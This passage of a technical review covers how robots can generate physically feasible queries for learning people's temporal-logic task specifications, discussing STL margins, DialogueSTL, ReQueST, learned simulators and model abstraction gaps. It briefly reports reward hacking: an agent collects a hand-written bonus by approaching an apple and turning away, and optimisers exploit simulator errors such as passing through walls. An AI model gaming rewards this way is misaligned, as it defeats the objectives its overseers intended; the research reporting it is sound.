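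In LtlTalk, a failed search could mean that the limit on trace length was too low. Bounded intervals remove this difficulty. Whether a trajectory satisfies F[0,8] depends only on its first 8 seconds, so the interval determines how far ahead the solver must look.

However, the proof applies only to the sampled model. With samples every half second, "within 7.1 s" and "within 7.4 s" cover the same sample times, up to 7.0 s, so the solver reports them as equivalent. But a robot that arrives at 7.25 s satisfies the second specification and not the first. Tumova and colleagues note that verification and synthesis for STL are undecidable in general, so some such simplification is hard to avoid.

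Finer sampling takes more computation. Mixed-integer programming is NP-hard, and the number of δ variables grows with the number of sample times and the complexity of the formula. Keeping a robot out of a rectangular area takes about four δ variables per sample time, one for each side the robot might be on. A one-minute query sampled every half second would need 484 for a single obstacle.

The global search also requires linear or convex dynamics, which a car that steers does not have. One alternative is to replace max and min with smooth approximations and follow gradients. This handles more complicated robots, but it finds only local optima and needs a good starting guess, so a failed search does not prove that no distinguishing trajectory exists.

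The approximation needs care when one formula has to fail. Tumova and colleagues describe a smooth maximum that never exceeds the true one, so it is safe for proving that a trajectory satisfies F p but not that it violates F p. If the predicate has the values 0.1 and −1 at two sample times, the true maximum is 0.1 and the trajectory satisfies F p. With its sharpness set to 1, the approximation gives about −0.17, which wrongly indicates a violation. A query generator should therefore write the requirement that F p fail as G ¬p and use a smooth minimum that never exceeds the true minimum. It can also recompute the exact robustness of both formulas before showing anyone the trajectory.

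### How large should the margin be?

A robot never follows a planned trajectory exactly. Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues (2022) state in *Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications* that if a trajectory satisfies a formula with robustness k, every trajectory that stays closer than k to it at all times also satisfies the formula. Applied to φ and ¬ψ, this means a query with margin m still separates the candidates if the robot always stays closer than m to the plan. For the predicate x − 6 ≥ 0, the margin is a distance in metres, but predicates in other units need rescaling first.

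With a tracking error of up to 0.2 m, the robot can reliably perform the query that distinguishes a 4-second deadline from an 8-second one. The query for 7.5 and 8 seconds has barely enough margin. For 7.8 and 8 seconds, the best margin is 0.1 m, so the robot might miss both deadlines or meet both. A learner can partly compensate by recording the robot's actual trajectory and evaluating both formulas on it. If the formulas give the same result, the robot should try again before anyone gives a verdict.

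A fixed margin accounts for disturbances only crudely, because their effects can build up over time and a controller can partly correct them. Bahari Kordabad, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Triggered Robust MPC for Temporal Logic Specifications*, handle this more precisely for LTL tasks. Their controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead, and each plan must respect its constraints under every disturbance up to a known size. They apply it to a robot that moves between two rooms with a sliding door. They aim to satisfy one specification, whereas a query would have to satisfy one formula and violate another under every such disturbance.

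The margin can also cover the gaps between sample times. At 1 m/s, the robot moves 0.5 m between samples, so a solver could place one sample on each side of a wall 0.4 m thick and treat the wall as avoided. A margin of 0.25 m on both sides widens the forbidden strip to 0.9 m, so consecutive samples can no longer fall on opposite sides of it. In general, the margin should be at least half the distance the robot can cover between samples.

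Finally, the person has to be able to see the difference. If the robot ends up 5 cm short of a line, an observer across the room may well think it reached the line. Small differences in time are also hard to see. In the best query for distinguishing deadlines of 7.5 and 8 seconds, the robot arrives after 7.75 seconds, and few people could tell without a stopwatch which deadline it met. A large margin in metres doesn't guarantee a large margin in seconds, because a fast robot travels far in a short time. Tumova and colleagues mention a separate temporal robustness, which measures how much delay or advance a trajectory tolerates. For deadlines, a query generator should probably require both spatial and temporal robustness.

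Showing people the formulas is unlikely to be a good substitute. According to Siu and colleagues (2024), earlier work found that people could not use formal specifications, presented in various ways, to validate even simple robot behaviours. The team then tried to help people do this with STL through active learning, meaning the classroom teaching method, but accuracy was still not high. These results concern checking a robot's policy against a specification. Judging a single motion may be easier, but the results don't show that.

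Environment-relative equivalence sorts formulas into groups, which Roy and Huang use to bound the number of questions, but "not separable with margin m" does not sort formulas in this way. With candidate deadlines of 7.4, 7.8 and 8.2 seconds and a required margin of 0.3 m, for example, the learner cannot separate 7.4 from 7.8, or 7.8 from 8.2, because the best margin for each pair is 0.2 m. But it can separate 7.4 from 8.2 with a margin of 0.4 m, using a query that shows an arrival at 7.8 seconds. That query is clear for both candidates it compares, but if the nurse's own limit is 7.8 seconds, she has to judge a borderline case. Whichever answer she gives, the learner keeps a deadline that is off by 0.4 seconds. That error may be tolerable for a delivery, but the result is only approximately right.

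The learner can find a deadline faster because a later deadline is always easier to meet, a property Bartocci and colleagues call positive polarity. If the nurse accepts an arrival at time t, the learner can rule out every deadline earlier than t. If she rejects it, the learner can rule out every deadline from t onwards. Suppose her deadline is somewhere between 7 and 15 seconds. By always choosing an arrival in the middle of the remaining range, the learner narrows it to half a second with four questions, which is the limit at a speed of 1 m/s and a margin of 0.25 m.

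### Learners that ask about signals

Alexis Linard and Jana Tůmová built an active learner for STL in *Active Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020). It starts without data, queries what they call the system under test, and refines its formula with each answer. According to *STL Satisfaction Visualization for Temporal Logic Inference*, a master's thesis proposal from their university, KTH, the learner generates example signals and queries the system about whether each one satisfies the system's specification. Neither the paper's abstract nor the proposal mentions equations of motion or actuator limits on these signals, so neither gives reason to assume that a robot could follow them.

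This may matter less for Linard and Tůmová than it would for the nurse, because they want to model how an unknown system behaves, including its limits. If the learner proposes a signal that is too fast for the system, the answer "no" is correct and informative. When the target is a person's requirement, the learner can't tell whether "no" means that the robot cannot do something or that it should not. Bartocci and colleagues define active mining of STL formulas as using the system, or a model of it, to generate new behaviours. Behaviours generated by the real system are necessarily feasible, but they show what the system does rather than what someone wants from it.

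The KTH proposal was to add a human expert to the 2020 learner, with autonomous driving as the test case. The program would draw positive and negative signals for the expert to label, and the expert could also draw their own. Dynamics matter once a person judges the signals, because a hand-drawn line through traffic can easily contain a turn that no car could make.

Existing work provides much of what a feasible query generator would need. Any program that finds a trajectory for a single STL formula can also find one that distinguishes φ from ψ, since φ ∧ ¬ψ is itself an STL formula. *Optimization-Based Trace Synthesis for Complex STL Specifications* (2024) uses mixed-integer programming with a simple vehicle model to generate traces for complicated formulas about traffic. It was motivated by the need to formalise the disturbance scenarios in ISO 34502, a standard for automated driving. Engineers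 want to check whether their formulas conflict with one another and match what they had in mind, which is close to what a distinguishing query does. The vehicle model is deliberately simple because the scenarios have to apply to many different vehicles, so a trace that is feasible for the model may still be too demanding for a particular robot.

*Inference of Multi-Class STL Specifications for Multi-Label Human-Robot Encounters* (Linard, Torre and colleagues, 2022) comes even closer to generating distinguishing trajectories, although it uses them as test data and not as questions. It defines three classes of motion by STL formulas and uses mixed-integer programming to generate 500 trajectories, covering every combination of classes. A trajectory that belongs only to class 1 separates the formula for class 1 from the other two. The paper's description of this data set gives no speed or acceleration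 limits, which would affect which combinations are possible. Classes 1 and 3 require the robot to stay at x ≤ −2 until time 15, while class 2 requires x ≥ 6 from time 25, so a trajectory in class 2 and either of the others has to cover at least 8 units in 10 time steps. A robot limited to 0.7 units per step could not produce any of the 150 trajectories in those combinations.

### Asking for the number directly

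DialogueSTL asks the user in words for much of what the other learners try to infer from trajectories. It first appears in *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Mohammadinejad, Thomason and Deshmukh, 2022) and later in *Systematic Translation from Natural Language Robot Task Descriptions to STL* (Mohammadinejad, Paul and colleagues, 2025). Like LtlTalk, it starts from a typed command and one or more demonstrations in a grid world. It can then ask what order to do the tasks in, which object or place the user means, and how much time is allowed. It asks the user to reword any phrase it doesn't recognise.

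For "turn on the lamp and pick up the cube", DialogueSTL generates nine formulas with their time limits left open. A question about the order of the two tasks removes six, and the demonstration selects one of the remaining three. With the user's answers filled in, this formula requires the lamp to be on at some point within 15 seconds and the robot to be holding the purple cube within 10 seconds of that point.

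Asking directly about a time limit requires no solver or robot, and it may be the easiest way to learn a deadline. But the robot may not be able to meet the limit given. The nurse can answer "6.5 seconds" as easily as "8 seconds", so someone still has to check the number against the equations of motion. Many people also have no number in mind until they have seen the robot move.

Verbal questions can also fail to distinguish candidates. Mohammadinejad and colleagues suggest that the program could ask whether "turn on the lamp and then pick up the cube" is acceptable, instead of asking about the order. They treat a "yes" as evidence that the order is required, and delete the formula that requires both tasks in any order. But that formula also accepts this sequence, so a "yes" is no reason to delete it.

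The 2022 version also inserts delays between the actions of a demonstration and asks the user to label the results. These queries about behaviour test time limits directly. Assuming that the robot can pause anywhere is reasonable in a grid world. But a robot moving at 1 m/s with the brakes from the example needs 2 seconds and 1 m to stop, so inserting a pause into its trajectory changes the motion before and after it.

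### Choosing between two trajectories

In 2017 work on active preference learning, Sadigh and colleagues generated queries subject to vehicle dynamics, but they learned a reward function rather than a formula. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), from the dinner-table project, describes the 2017 method as relying on a person's preferences between pairs of trajectories. The method selects each pair by "maximum volume removal".

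The reward of a trajectory ξ is a weighted sum w · Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) lists features of the trajectory and w contains the unknown weights. If the person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, then w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0. This condition cuts the space of possible weights with a flat plane and removes everything on one side. For a person who never errs, the learner looks for controls for the two trajectories that achieve

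max over A, B, of min{ P(w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0), P(w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) < 0) },

where P is the learner's current belief about the weights and both trajectories obey the equations of motion. The best possible pair splits the belief in half, so that either answer removes as much as possible. If people sometimes err, an answer should only make the weights on one side less likely.

Suppose the nurse dislikes both late deliveries and hard acceleration, so that a trajectory's penalty is its arrival time plus c times its acceleration, with c unknown and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 8. If the robot accelerates at a constant rate a up to 1 m/s, it arrives after 6 + 1/(2a) seconds. At 0.5 m/s² it takes 7 seconds, and at 0.25 m/s² it takes 8. She will prefer the faster trajectory if 7 + 0.5c is less than 8 + 0.25c, that is, if c is below 4. Her choice between the two therefore rules out half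 of the possible values of c. If the model left out the robot's acceleration limit, a query could include a trajectory that accelerates at 1 m/s² and arrives after 6.5 seconds, which the robot cannot execute.

If c is 2 or less, the robot's best option is always to accelerate as hard as it can. Further questions might still distinguish c = 1 from c = 1.5, for instance by comparing trajectories in which the robot leaves slightly late, but given the robot's limits, the answers would not change how it drives. The learner can therefore stop before it identifies the exact target, as with equivalent formulas in the hospital.

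A preference gives different information from a verdict, though. The nurse may prefer a delivery in 7 seconds to one in 8 and find both too slow, and a weighted sum has no natural way to represent a deadline after which the delivery is useless. It is also unclear how to use pairs to learn formulas. We could show her one trajectory that only φ accepts and another that only ψ accepts, but for "within 4 s" and "within 8 s" no such pair exists, because every trajectory that meets the early deadline also meets the late one. The optimisation still carries over, since the equations of motion and the actuator limits stay the same and only the objective changes, from splitting a belief about weights to separating two formulas by a margin. However, it needs equations that someone has written down, which a robot with a learned model of its dynamics may not have.

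## ReQueST: queries generated by a learned simulator

A robot without written equations of motion may still have a simulator that takes a starting state and a list of actions and returns what would happen next. If the simulator is a neural network trained on recordings, a solver usually cannot break it down into constraints and nobody can list its states, so the learner has to run it and look at the rollouts.

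### Sampling rollouts

The simplest way to find a query is to sample:

1. Choose n action sequences at random and run each one in the simulator.
2. Convert each rollout into a trace by working out which propositions hold at each step.
3. Evaluate every candidate specification on every trace.
4. Discard the traces on which all candidates agree, and show the person one of the others, preferably one that about half the candidates accept.

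Suppose the candidates in the hospital with the extra door are F b, F c and F(b ∧ F c). All three accept {a}{b}{c}, so the learner discards that trace. Only F b accepts {a}{b}{a}, and only F(b ∧ F c) rejects {a}{c}{b}, so either trace would make a good query. The nurse labels only the trace she is shown, because a program evaluates the candidates on all the others.

If a random rollout separates two candidates with probability p, then n independent rollouts all miss the disagreement with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

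| Frequency of disagreement | Missed by 100 rollouts | Missed by 1,000 | Missed by 10,000 | Rollouts for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | almost never | almost never | 149 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | about 3,000 |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | about 300,000 |

The last column is roughly 3/p. Small values of p are common in practice, as with Roy and Huang's wrong hypotheses, because p shrinks quickly as a rollout needs more correct choices. If two candidates differ only after ten particular moves, and the robot picks each move at random from four directions, p is 4⁻¹⁰, or about one in a million, and the learner would need about three million rollouts.

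### Searching for disagreement

A directed search starts with some action sequence, scores the resulting rollout, and changes the actions to raise the score. For two STL formulas, robustness provides a suitable score:

D(τ) = max{ min(ρ(φ), −ρ(ψ)), min(−ρ(φ), ρ(ψ)) }.

D is positive when the trajectory τ clearly satisfies one formula and violates the other. For example, with the deadlines of 4 and 8 seconds for reaching a counter 6 m away, a robot that travels 3 m in 4 seconds and 5 m in 8 misses both. Its robustness values are −3 and −1, so D = −1. This score lets the search detect that another metre by the later deadline would bring the rollout to the boundary, which a plain result of "no disagreement" would not show.

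If the simulator is a neural network, the search can calculate how D changes with each action and follow the gradient. Otherwise it can use the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences, keeps the best few, samples new ones close to them, and repeats. Neither method works well with LTL formulas over true-or-false propositions, because D jumps straight from −1 to 1. The designer then has to supply a graded substitute, such as the robot's distance from the ward.

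### The ReQueST objective

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built a directed search of this kind for reward learning, called ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"). The user knows which states are good and which are unsafe. The agent has to learn this, as well as how the environment works. ReQueST first uses existing recordings to train a generative model of starting states and a model of the dynamics. It then generates hypothetical trajectories, asks the user to label them, trains a reward model on the labels, and repeats. It doesn't interact with the real environment while it is querying the user.

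Each query is a trajectory τ, made up of states s₀, s₁, … and actions a₀, a₁, …, that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where log p(τ) = log p(s₀) + Σ log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

J measures how informative the user's labels would be. The second term measures how likely the trajectory is under the learned model, and λ ≥ 0 sets its weight. The search chooses the states as well as the actions, so without the second term it could choose a state that doesn't follow from the one before it.

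The exact value of an answer is too expensive to compute, so ReQueST uses four substitutes for J:

- High predicted reward. If the reward model overrates some behaviour, the user can correct it before an agent learns to exploit the mistake.
- Low predicted reward, which produces examples of what the model believes to be unsafe.
- Uncertainty, measured by the disagreement within an ensemble of reward models trained on the same labels.
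- Novelty, meaning distance from the trajectories that the user has already labelled.

The uncertainty criterion comes closest to a distinguishing query, with an ensemble of neural networks in place of a set of formulas.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on handwritten digits, a two-dimensional navigation task and the video game Car Racing, always with simulated users. They report that its reward models transferred to new starting conditions significantly better than those of earlier methods, and that it corrected reward hacking before the agent was deployed.

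They also varied λ to see how the balance between realism and informativeness affects learning. For their navigation result they set λ to 0, so those queries could include movements the agent couldn't make. This does limited damage because the user labels individual steps as good, unsafe or neutral. A position inside a trap is unsafe however the agent got there, so a trajectory that jumps into the trap still yields a correct label.

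### Replacing rewards with formulas

The same jump would spoil a query about formulas. Whether the robot disinfected before it entered the ward depends on its whole route, and the nurse gives one verdict on that route. If the trajectory skips the disinfection room by passing through a wall, she has to judge that impossible step. A specification learner therefore needs the realism term more than ReQueST's navigation agent did.

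How large λ should be is hard to say in general. In the hospital without the extra door, let J be 1 if F c and F(b ∧ F c) disagree on a trajectory and 0 if they agree. Suppose the learned model gives a drive through the wall a log-probability of −20 and an ordinary drive one of −5. The search prefers the wall when

1 − 20λ > −5λ,

that is, when λ is below about 0.067. With a larger λ it returns the ordinary drive, on which the candidates agree, and the learner can see that it has no query to ask. The threshold depends on the model's numbers, which nobody knows in advance.

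The sum also penalises long trajectories. If each step of a normal drive has probability 0.9, fifty steps have a log-probability of −5.3, about the same as a single jump with probability 0.5%. A long legitimate route can therefore score as badly as a short impossible one. For formulas, requiring every step to exceed a minimum probability would probably work better than summing over the whole trajectory.

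Formulas have an advantage when informative rollouts are scarce, because one correct verdict on a distinguishing trace permanently rules out a candidate formula, while a neural reward model needs many examples of the same event. But someone has to provide the propositions. ReQueST can learn a reward directly from images, whereas a formula about the ward needs a program that recognises the ward in a simulated image.

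Like failed sampling, a failed search doesn't prove that the candidates are equivalent, and the simulator may leave out the place where they differ. When the current environment offers no good question, another option is to change the environment. *CRED* (2026), which also learns rewards, searches over environments as well as trajectories, because the dynamics determine which trajectories are feasible and therefore how informative a comparison can be. LtlTalk similarly lets its solver choose the map.

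### Apples, cliffs and human labellers

ReQueST's first tests used simple two-dimensional worlds and programs as labellers. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) moved it to a three-dimensional arena, which the agent sees in first person. Two apples lie in the open and a third lies behind a gate, which opens when the agent steps on a button. The agent eats an apple by moving close to it. In one version of the arena, the agent can fall off the edge. In the other, it must not touch two red blocks, because the distance between them encodes its reward and moving them would corrupt the signal.

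Twenty contractors were told to stay safe while exploring the arenas. They spent 160 person-hours and produced about 15,000 recordings, which the team used to train a simulator that predicts images. A contractor then watched short simulated clips and drew a curve under each one to show how well the agent was doing from moment to moment. The first 500 clips came from random actions. For the next 200, the team optimised the actions for the highest or lowest predicted reward. This feedback took ten person-hours.

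Unlike the original method, this search changes only the actions, and the simulator computes the images that follow. Every query is therefore a rollout of the learned model, and there is no λ to tune. The real arena may still behave differently from the model.

In the arena with the cliff, the ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent acting at random ate one and fell off in about half of its episodes. A conventional reinforcement learning agent ate all three, but it fell more than 900 times while learning, even in the best case. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, including those during data collection. All of them were contractors' mistakes, and leaving recordings with unsafe states out of the training data did not significantly affect the deployed agent's safety.

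These results are better evidence about learning in a simulator than about choosing queries. Performance levelled off after roughly 250 clips, but that test used a mix of random and optimised clips, so it is unclear how much the optimised ones helped. The optimised clips also weren't chosen for disagreement.

Only about ten of the 500 random clips (the 2% in the first row of the table) showed an apple being eaten. Ten would be plenty for a learner of formulas, but they were too few for a reward model trained on simple labels of good, unsafe and neutral, and the resulting agent ate barely one apple.

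Recognising that an apple has been eaten also takes two moments, one with the apple in view and a later one without it. The main reward model judged single images, so Rahtz and colleagues added a hand-written bonus for a high predicted reward followed quickly by a low one. The agent learned to collect the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away. A temporal formula can describe the sequence directly, but it needs a proposition that is true when the apple has gone and false when the agent has looked elsewhere. This would move much of the difficulty from the reward to the program that recognises propositions.

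### A feasible query can still be dangerous

A distinguishing trace, by definition, violates one of the two candidate specifications. The more evenly the learner's belief is split between them, the better the query, but the closer the trace's chance of being forbidden is to one half. If a robot physically performs five such queries, each with an even and independent chance of being unacceptable, it will break the user's requirement at least once with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The harm may be only a misplaced bowl at a dinner table, but it could be much greater in a hospital.

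Let s mean that the robot is within a metre of the staircase, and let the candidates be F c and F c ∧ G ¬s. Any trace that separates them must take the robot both to the ward and within a metre of the stairs, in either order. If the robot reaches the ward first, it could finish by falling down the stairs. Each formula has the same truth value for this fall as for a harmless pass at 90 cm, and the environment model permits the fall because robots can fall down stairs.

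If someone has already written down a safety rule κ, the learner can restrict its search to

L(E) ∩ L(κ) ∩ (L(φ) △ L(ψ)).

This handles hazards that people have thought of. But the learner may be asking because it doesn't know what is hazardous, and a rule that excluded every doubtful case would leave it nothing to ask. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019), the post announcing the method, gives the examples of driving a robot into a ditch and writing an embarrassing email to one's boss. An agent should be able to learn not to do these things without doing them first.

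With a simulator, the nurse can watch a video of the robot at the top of the stairs without the real robot going near them. This is the best argument for simulated queries, and it applies even where the robot could easily perform the behaviour. The argument doesn't extend to collecting the simulator's training data, and a simulator trained on data without accidents may depict them badly. Safe recordings were enough for Rahtz and colleagues because a person can mark the agent down for approaching the edge, before it falls. They point out that some hazards have no such warning zone, as when a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor. They suggest recording dropped plastic cups instead, in the hope that the simulator will generalise.

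The video also has to be good enough to judge. In the 3D arena, apples flickered in and out, and long rollouts sometimes became a jumble of colours. The instructions told contractors to draw a zero if they couldn't see what was happening, and to treat an apple that vanished and reappeared as a new one. If a formula requires two apples, a rollout in which the agent eats the same apple twice would be a spurious trace, and the person would be labelling a defect of the simulator. A formula learner should at least let the person answer "can't tell", and that answer should eliminate no candidate formulas.

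### Searches that find the simulator's mistakes

Optimising a trajectory can lead systematically to a simulator's errors, which random rollouts encounter only by chance. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates this with a maze in which the learned model lets the agent pass through a wall and reach the goal in three steps instead of seven. A planner that minimises steps will choose that route. A person asked which route is better at the task may also prefer the shorter one, and that label would reward the error. The same person may reject the shorter route if asked which is more realistic.

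Distinguishing queries are especially prone to this problem. If two candidates agree on everything the real robot can do, the only traces that could separate them are ones the simulator gets wrong. Roy and Huang's learner discarded about 300 such equivalent candidates in an average run. A learner that ran an optimiser on each of them would search about 300 times for a trace that could only come from a simulator error. With enough computing time, it may well find one and again show the nurse a robot driving through a wall.

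ReQueST's realism term offers limited protection against trajectories the robot can't execute, because it measures how likely a trajectory is under the learned model. If the model wrongly predicts a gap in a wall with high probability, a trajectory through the gap gets a high score. An ensemble of models trained on the same data gives a better warning, since their predictions tend to differ where data are sparse. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe planners that already use these differences, by penalising uncertain states or ending a rollout when the uncertainty passes a threshold. A query generator could similarly look for trajectories on which the formulas disagree but the simulators agree, though it would miss some legitimate questions about unfamiliar situations.

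RENEW instead corrects the simulator. It picks starting states where an ensemble is uncertain, generates possible next states, has a labeler choose the most realistic one, and adjusts the dynamics model to make that state more likely. In mazes of 10 × 10 cells, 1,600 labels raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the starting states were chosen uniformly. With such labels alone, it took around a million to learn a simulator as accurate as one learned from a thousand recorded transitions.

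All the labels came from a program that knew the true dynamics. The maze experiment measured the model's accuracy and uncertainty but did not test whether a planner stopped exploiting the model. An accuracy of 97.2% still leaves many errors to exploit. If errors were independent, a 30-step path would be free of them only about 43% of the time, and an optimiser may favour paths that contain them.

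The most useful idea in RENEW for specification queries may be to ask separately whether a clip is physically possible. The nurse could first say whether the clip looks possible and then whether the behaviour is acceptable, and only the second answer would delete a candidate. This would make clear whether a "no" means "the robot can't" or "the robot shouldn't". People are good at noticing gross errors like a robot inside a wall, which are the kind Bhamidipaty and colleagues have in mind. They would be less likely to notice that the robot accelerates at 1 m/s² when its motors allow half that.

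### Letting a person drive the simulator

A person can also replace the optimiser. In DROPJ, the method from *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), a user deliberately drives both well and badly in a learned simulator of Car Racing. The program cuts the recordings into short clips and shows them in pairs. The user says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which one is better. Labels based on safety influence the reward model more than ordinary preferences do.

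ReQueST took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to optimise one 50-step clip. The 75 clips behind one of its best models took about four hours, during which the user had to wait. Driving ten episodes in the simulator took five minutes. The driver's clips were also more varied, with a diversity score of 25.64 against 14.38 for ReQueST. When both methods used the same kind of label, the agent trained on the driver's clips scored higher, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.06 over ten trials each), and the two agents did not differ in how often they left the road.

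The safety question had a clearer effect. The agent trained with it drove on the grass significantly less than agents trained on preferences alone, but it also drove more cautiously and covered less of the track. The benefit depends on correct answers. The agent's performance collapsed when Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted more than 15% of the answers about pairs with an unsafe clip.

The ReQueST paper describes training as completely safe, with no unsafe states visited. This excludes the 600 episodes driven in the original game to train the simulator, some of which included deliberately unsafe driving. Unsafe driving does no harm in a game. For a real car, the paper suggests using recordings of past failures and staging controlled accidents, such as gently hitting foam barriers.

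A driver who isn't maximising a score has less reason to look for gaps in simulated walls. But the driver doesn't know which candidate formulas remain, and DROPJ picks its clips at random. A specification learner could let the nurse or a technician steer the simulated robot around the hospital for a few minutes, evaluate all the candidates on the recording, and ask only about the parts where they disagree. If the candidates agree on the whole recording, the learner could fall back on an optimiser, though the optimiser might use a simulated door that doesn't exist in the real hospital.

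## When a symbolic trace has no physical counterpart

A hand-drawn map can include a door that doesn't exist as easily as a learned simulator can. In Roy and Huang's benchmarks, the model is the environment, so the agent can perform every trace that the search finds. But a hospital's model is a simplified description of a building and a robot, and the search relies on it just as heavily. The abstraction gap is the mismatch between what such a model permits and what the physical robot can do. Roboticists have studied this gap mainly for robots that carry out already specified tasks, so most of what follows about queries is an inference from their work.

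### From a floor plan to a graph

Raman and Kress-Gazit, in *Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors*, model a house for a robot that plays hide-and-seek. They divide the floor plan into convex polygons and draw a graph with one node per region and an edge between neighbouring regions. Their software then turns the graph into a formula. For the porch, it says

G( porch → X( porch ∨ living ∨ kitchen ) ).

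The formula rules out some impossible demands. For example, a robot that hears a whistle in the bedroom cannot be on the porch at the next step, because it has to pass through another region first. But the formula assumes that some controller can drive the robot across every edge. Tumova and colleagues build their graph in the same way, for a "fully actuated" robot, whose motors can push it in any direction. Most robots are more limited, so the graph can be wrong in several ways.

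Some edges may be impossible for the robot to cross. *Dynamics-Based Reactive Synthesis and Automated Revisions for High-Level Robot Control* (DeCastro, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives a common rule, which draws an edge between two regions whenever their closures intersect. A region's closure includes its boundary, so taken literally the rule connects two rooms that touch only at a corner. The rule also ignores the robot's size, so a 70 cm doorway produces an edge even if the robot is 80 cm wide.

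A move may also be possible from only part of a region. Hofmann's doctoral thesis, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024), compares two robots that can drive and pick things up. One has wheels that let it move in any direction, while the other has conventional wheels and must align itself carefully before it can reach an object. In a model with a single state for "at the table", both robots can pick up the object as soon as they arrive.

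Like the map of rooms in the deadline example, these graphs ignore duration. In *Automated Feedback For Unachievable High-Level Robot Behaviors*, Raman and Kress-Gazit count every move between adjacent regions as a single time step. DeCastro and colleagues describe a robot that must visit rooms A and B and avoid the door between them whenever it is closed. On the graph, the robot can always stop in time, but a robot with inertia may already be too close to stop when the door starts to close. Their method generates a suggested assumption for the specification, such as that the door never closes when the robot is within a metre of it. That is the distance the robot in the 6 m delivery example needs to stop from full speed.

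Finally, the robot may cross a region that the model leaves out. *Physically-Feasible Repair of Reactive, Linear Temporal Logic-based, High-Level Tasks* (Pacheck and Kress-Gazit, 2022) gives the example of a floor of nine squares and a skill that takes the robot from the lower left corner to the upper right. The skill runs along the bottom edge and up the right side, so it always passes through the lower right corner. Earlier models recorded only where a skill starts and ends, and a planner with such a model would use this skill even if the task forbade that corner. Pacheck and Kress-Gazit therefore run each skill several times and record the squares it crosses.

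### Simulation and bisimulation

Let R be the real robot in its building, E the model, and L(R) the set of traces that the robot can actually produce. One move of R takes it to the next change in the propositions. To compare R with E, we need a relation between real states x and model states q, written x ~ q. The model simulates the robot if there is a relation such that:

- the real starting state is related to the model's starting state;
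- related states have the same propositions;
- whenever x ~ q and the robot can move from x to x′, the model has a move from q to some q′ with x′ ~ q′.

If the model simulates the robot, it can match any real run move by move and produce the same trace, so L(R) ⊆ L(E). Conversely, if the robot simulates the model, L(E) ⊆ L(R). A bisimulation is a single relation that is a simulation in both directions, so L(E) = L(R).

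Two systems can have the same traces without being bisimilar. Suppose a robot that enters room b on the left can only continue to c, while one that enters on the right can only turn back to a. The model has a single state for b, with moves to both a and c. A robot can follow any trace of the model if it chooses the correct side in advance, but no real state allows both moves, so the systems are not bisimilar. The difference doesn't matter for a query whose route the robot plans in full before it sets off, but it does if wheel slip determines which side the robot enters on.

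To handle this kind of uncertainty, Hofmann maps a simple program without randomness to a detailed program with noisy sensors and actions. He defines a form of bisimulation that guarantees that the two are equivalent. The robot can then plan with the simple program and still deal with noise when it acts.

### Models that permit too much or too little

If L(R) ⊆ L(E), the model contains every trace the robot can execute, and possibly others. The robot may therefore be unable to execute a distinguishing trace that the search finds, but if the search finds none, the two formulas are equivalent for this robot. If L(E) ⊆ L(R), the robot can execute any trace the search finds. But finding none doesn't show that the formulas are equivalent for this robot, because the model may leave out a distinguishing trace that the robot can execute.

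The hospital shows both errors for the candidates F c and F(b ∧ F c):

| Map in the model | Actual building | What the search returns | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door between a and c | No such door | {a}{c} | The robot fails to perform the query |
| No such door | Door between a and c | No distinguishing trace | The learner discards one formula without asking |

The first error shows up as soon as the robot tries to perform the query. The second produces no query and no failed attempt, so it can go unnoticed for a long time. Even if the nurse wants the robot to disinfect first, a learner that prefers short formulas will return F c. A planner with the same incomplete map would still send the robot through b. But once someone adds the missing door to the planner's map, the planner may send the robot straight to the ward.

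A model can include traces the robot can't produce and also omit traces it does produce. Suppose that, on the floor of nine squares, ur means the upper right corner, lr means the lower right, and the candidate formulas are F ur and F ur ∧ G ¬lr. If a model records only the start and end of each skill, the robot is never in the lower right corner in any of its traces, so the two formulas agree on all of them. The actual robot passes through the lower right on every trip to the upper right, which satisfies the first formula and violates the second. The model includes a trace that goes straight from corner to corner, which the robot can't produce, and omits the one through the lower right, which it does produce.

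Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane (2025), in *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks*, argue that a specification only has to separate good behaviour from bad among the traces a robot can produce, and may be arbitrary elsewhere. This supports treating environment-relative equivalence as good enough. But their argument concerns the traces the robot can produce, and a learner can only search the traces its model allows. When a rival formula is equivalent to the learner's current one on a given map, storing the rival with that map would be safer than deleting it. If a door is later added to the map, the learner can compare the two formulas again.

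### An optimistic and a pessimistic model

A learner can guard against both errors by keeping two models. Mattila, Mo and Murray (2015), in *An Iterative Abstraction Algorithm for Reactive Correct-by-Construction Controller Synthesis*, do this for robot controllers. They divide the continuous space into regions and let f(x, u) be the state that the system reaches from x in one time step under the control u. They then build two graphs over the same regions:

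- The optimistic graph has an edge from X to Y if, for some x in X, some control u takes f(x, u) into Y.
- The pessimistic graph has an edge from X to Y if, for every x in X, some control u takes f(x, u) into Y.

Reading traces once per time step, this gives

L(E_pessimistic) ⊆ L(R) ⊆ L(E_optimistic).

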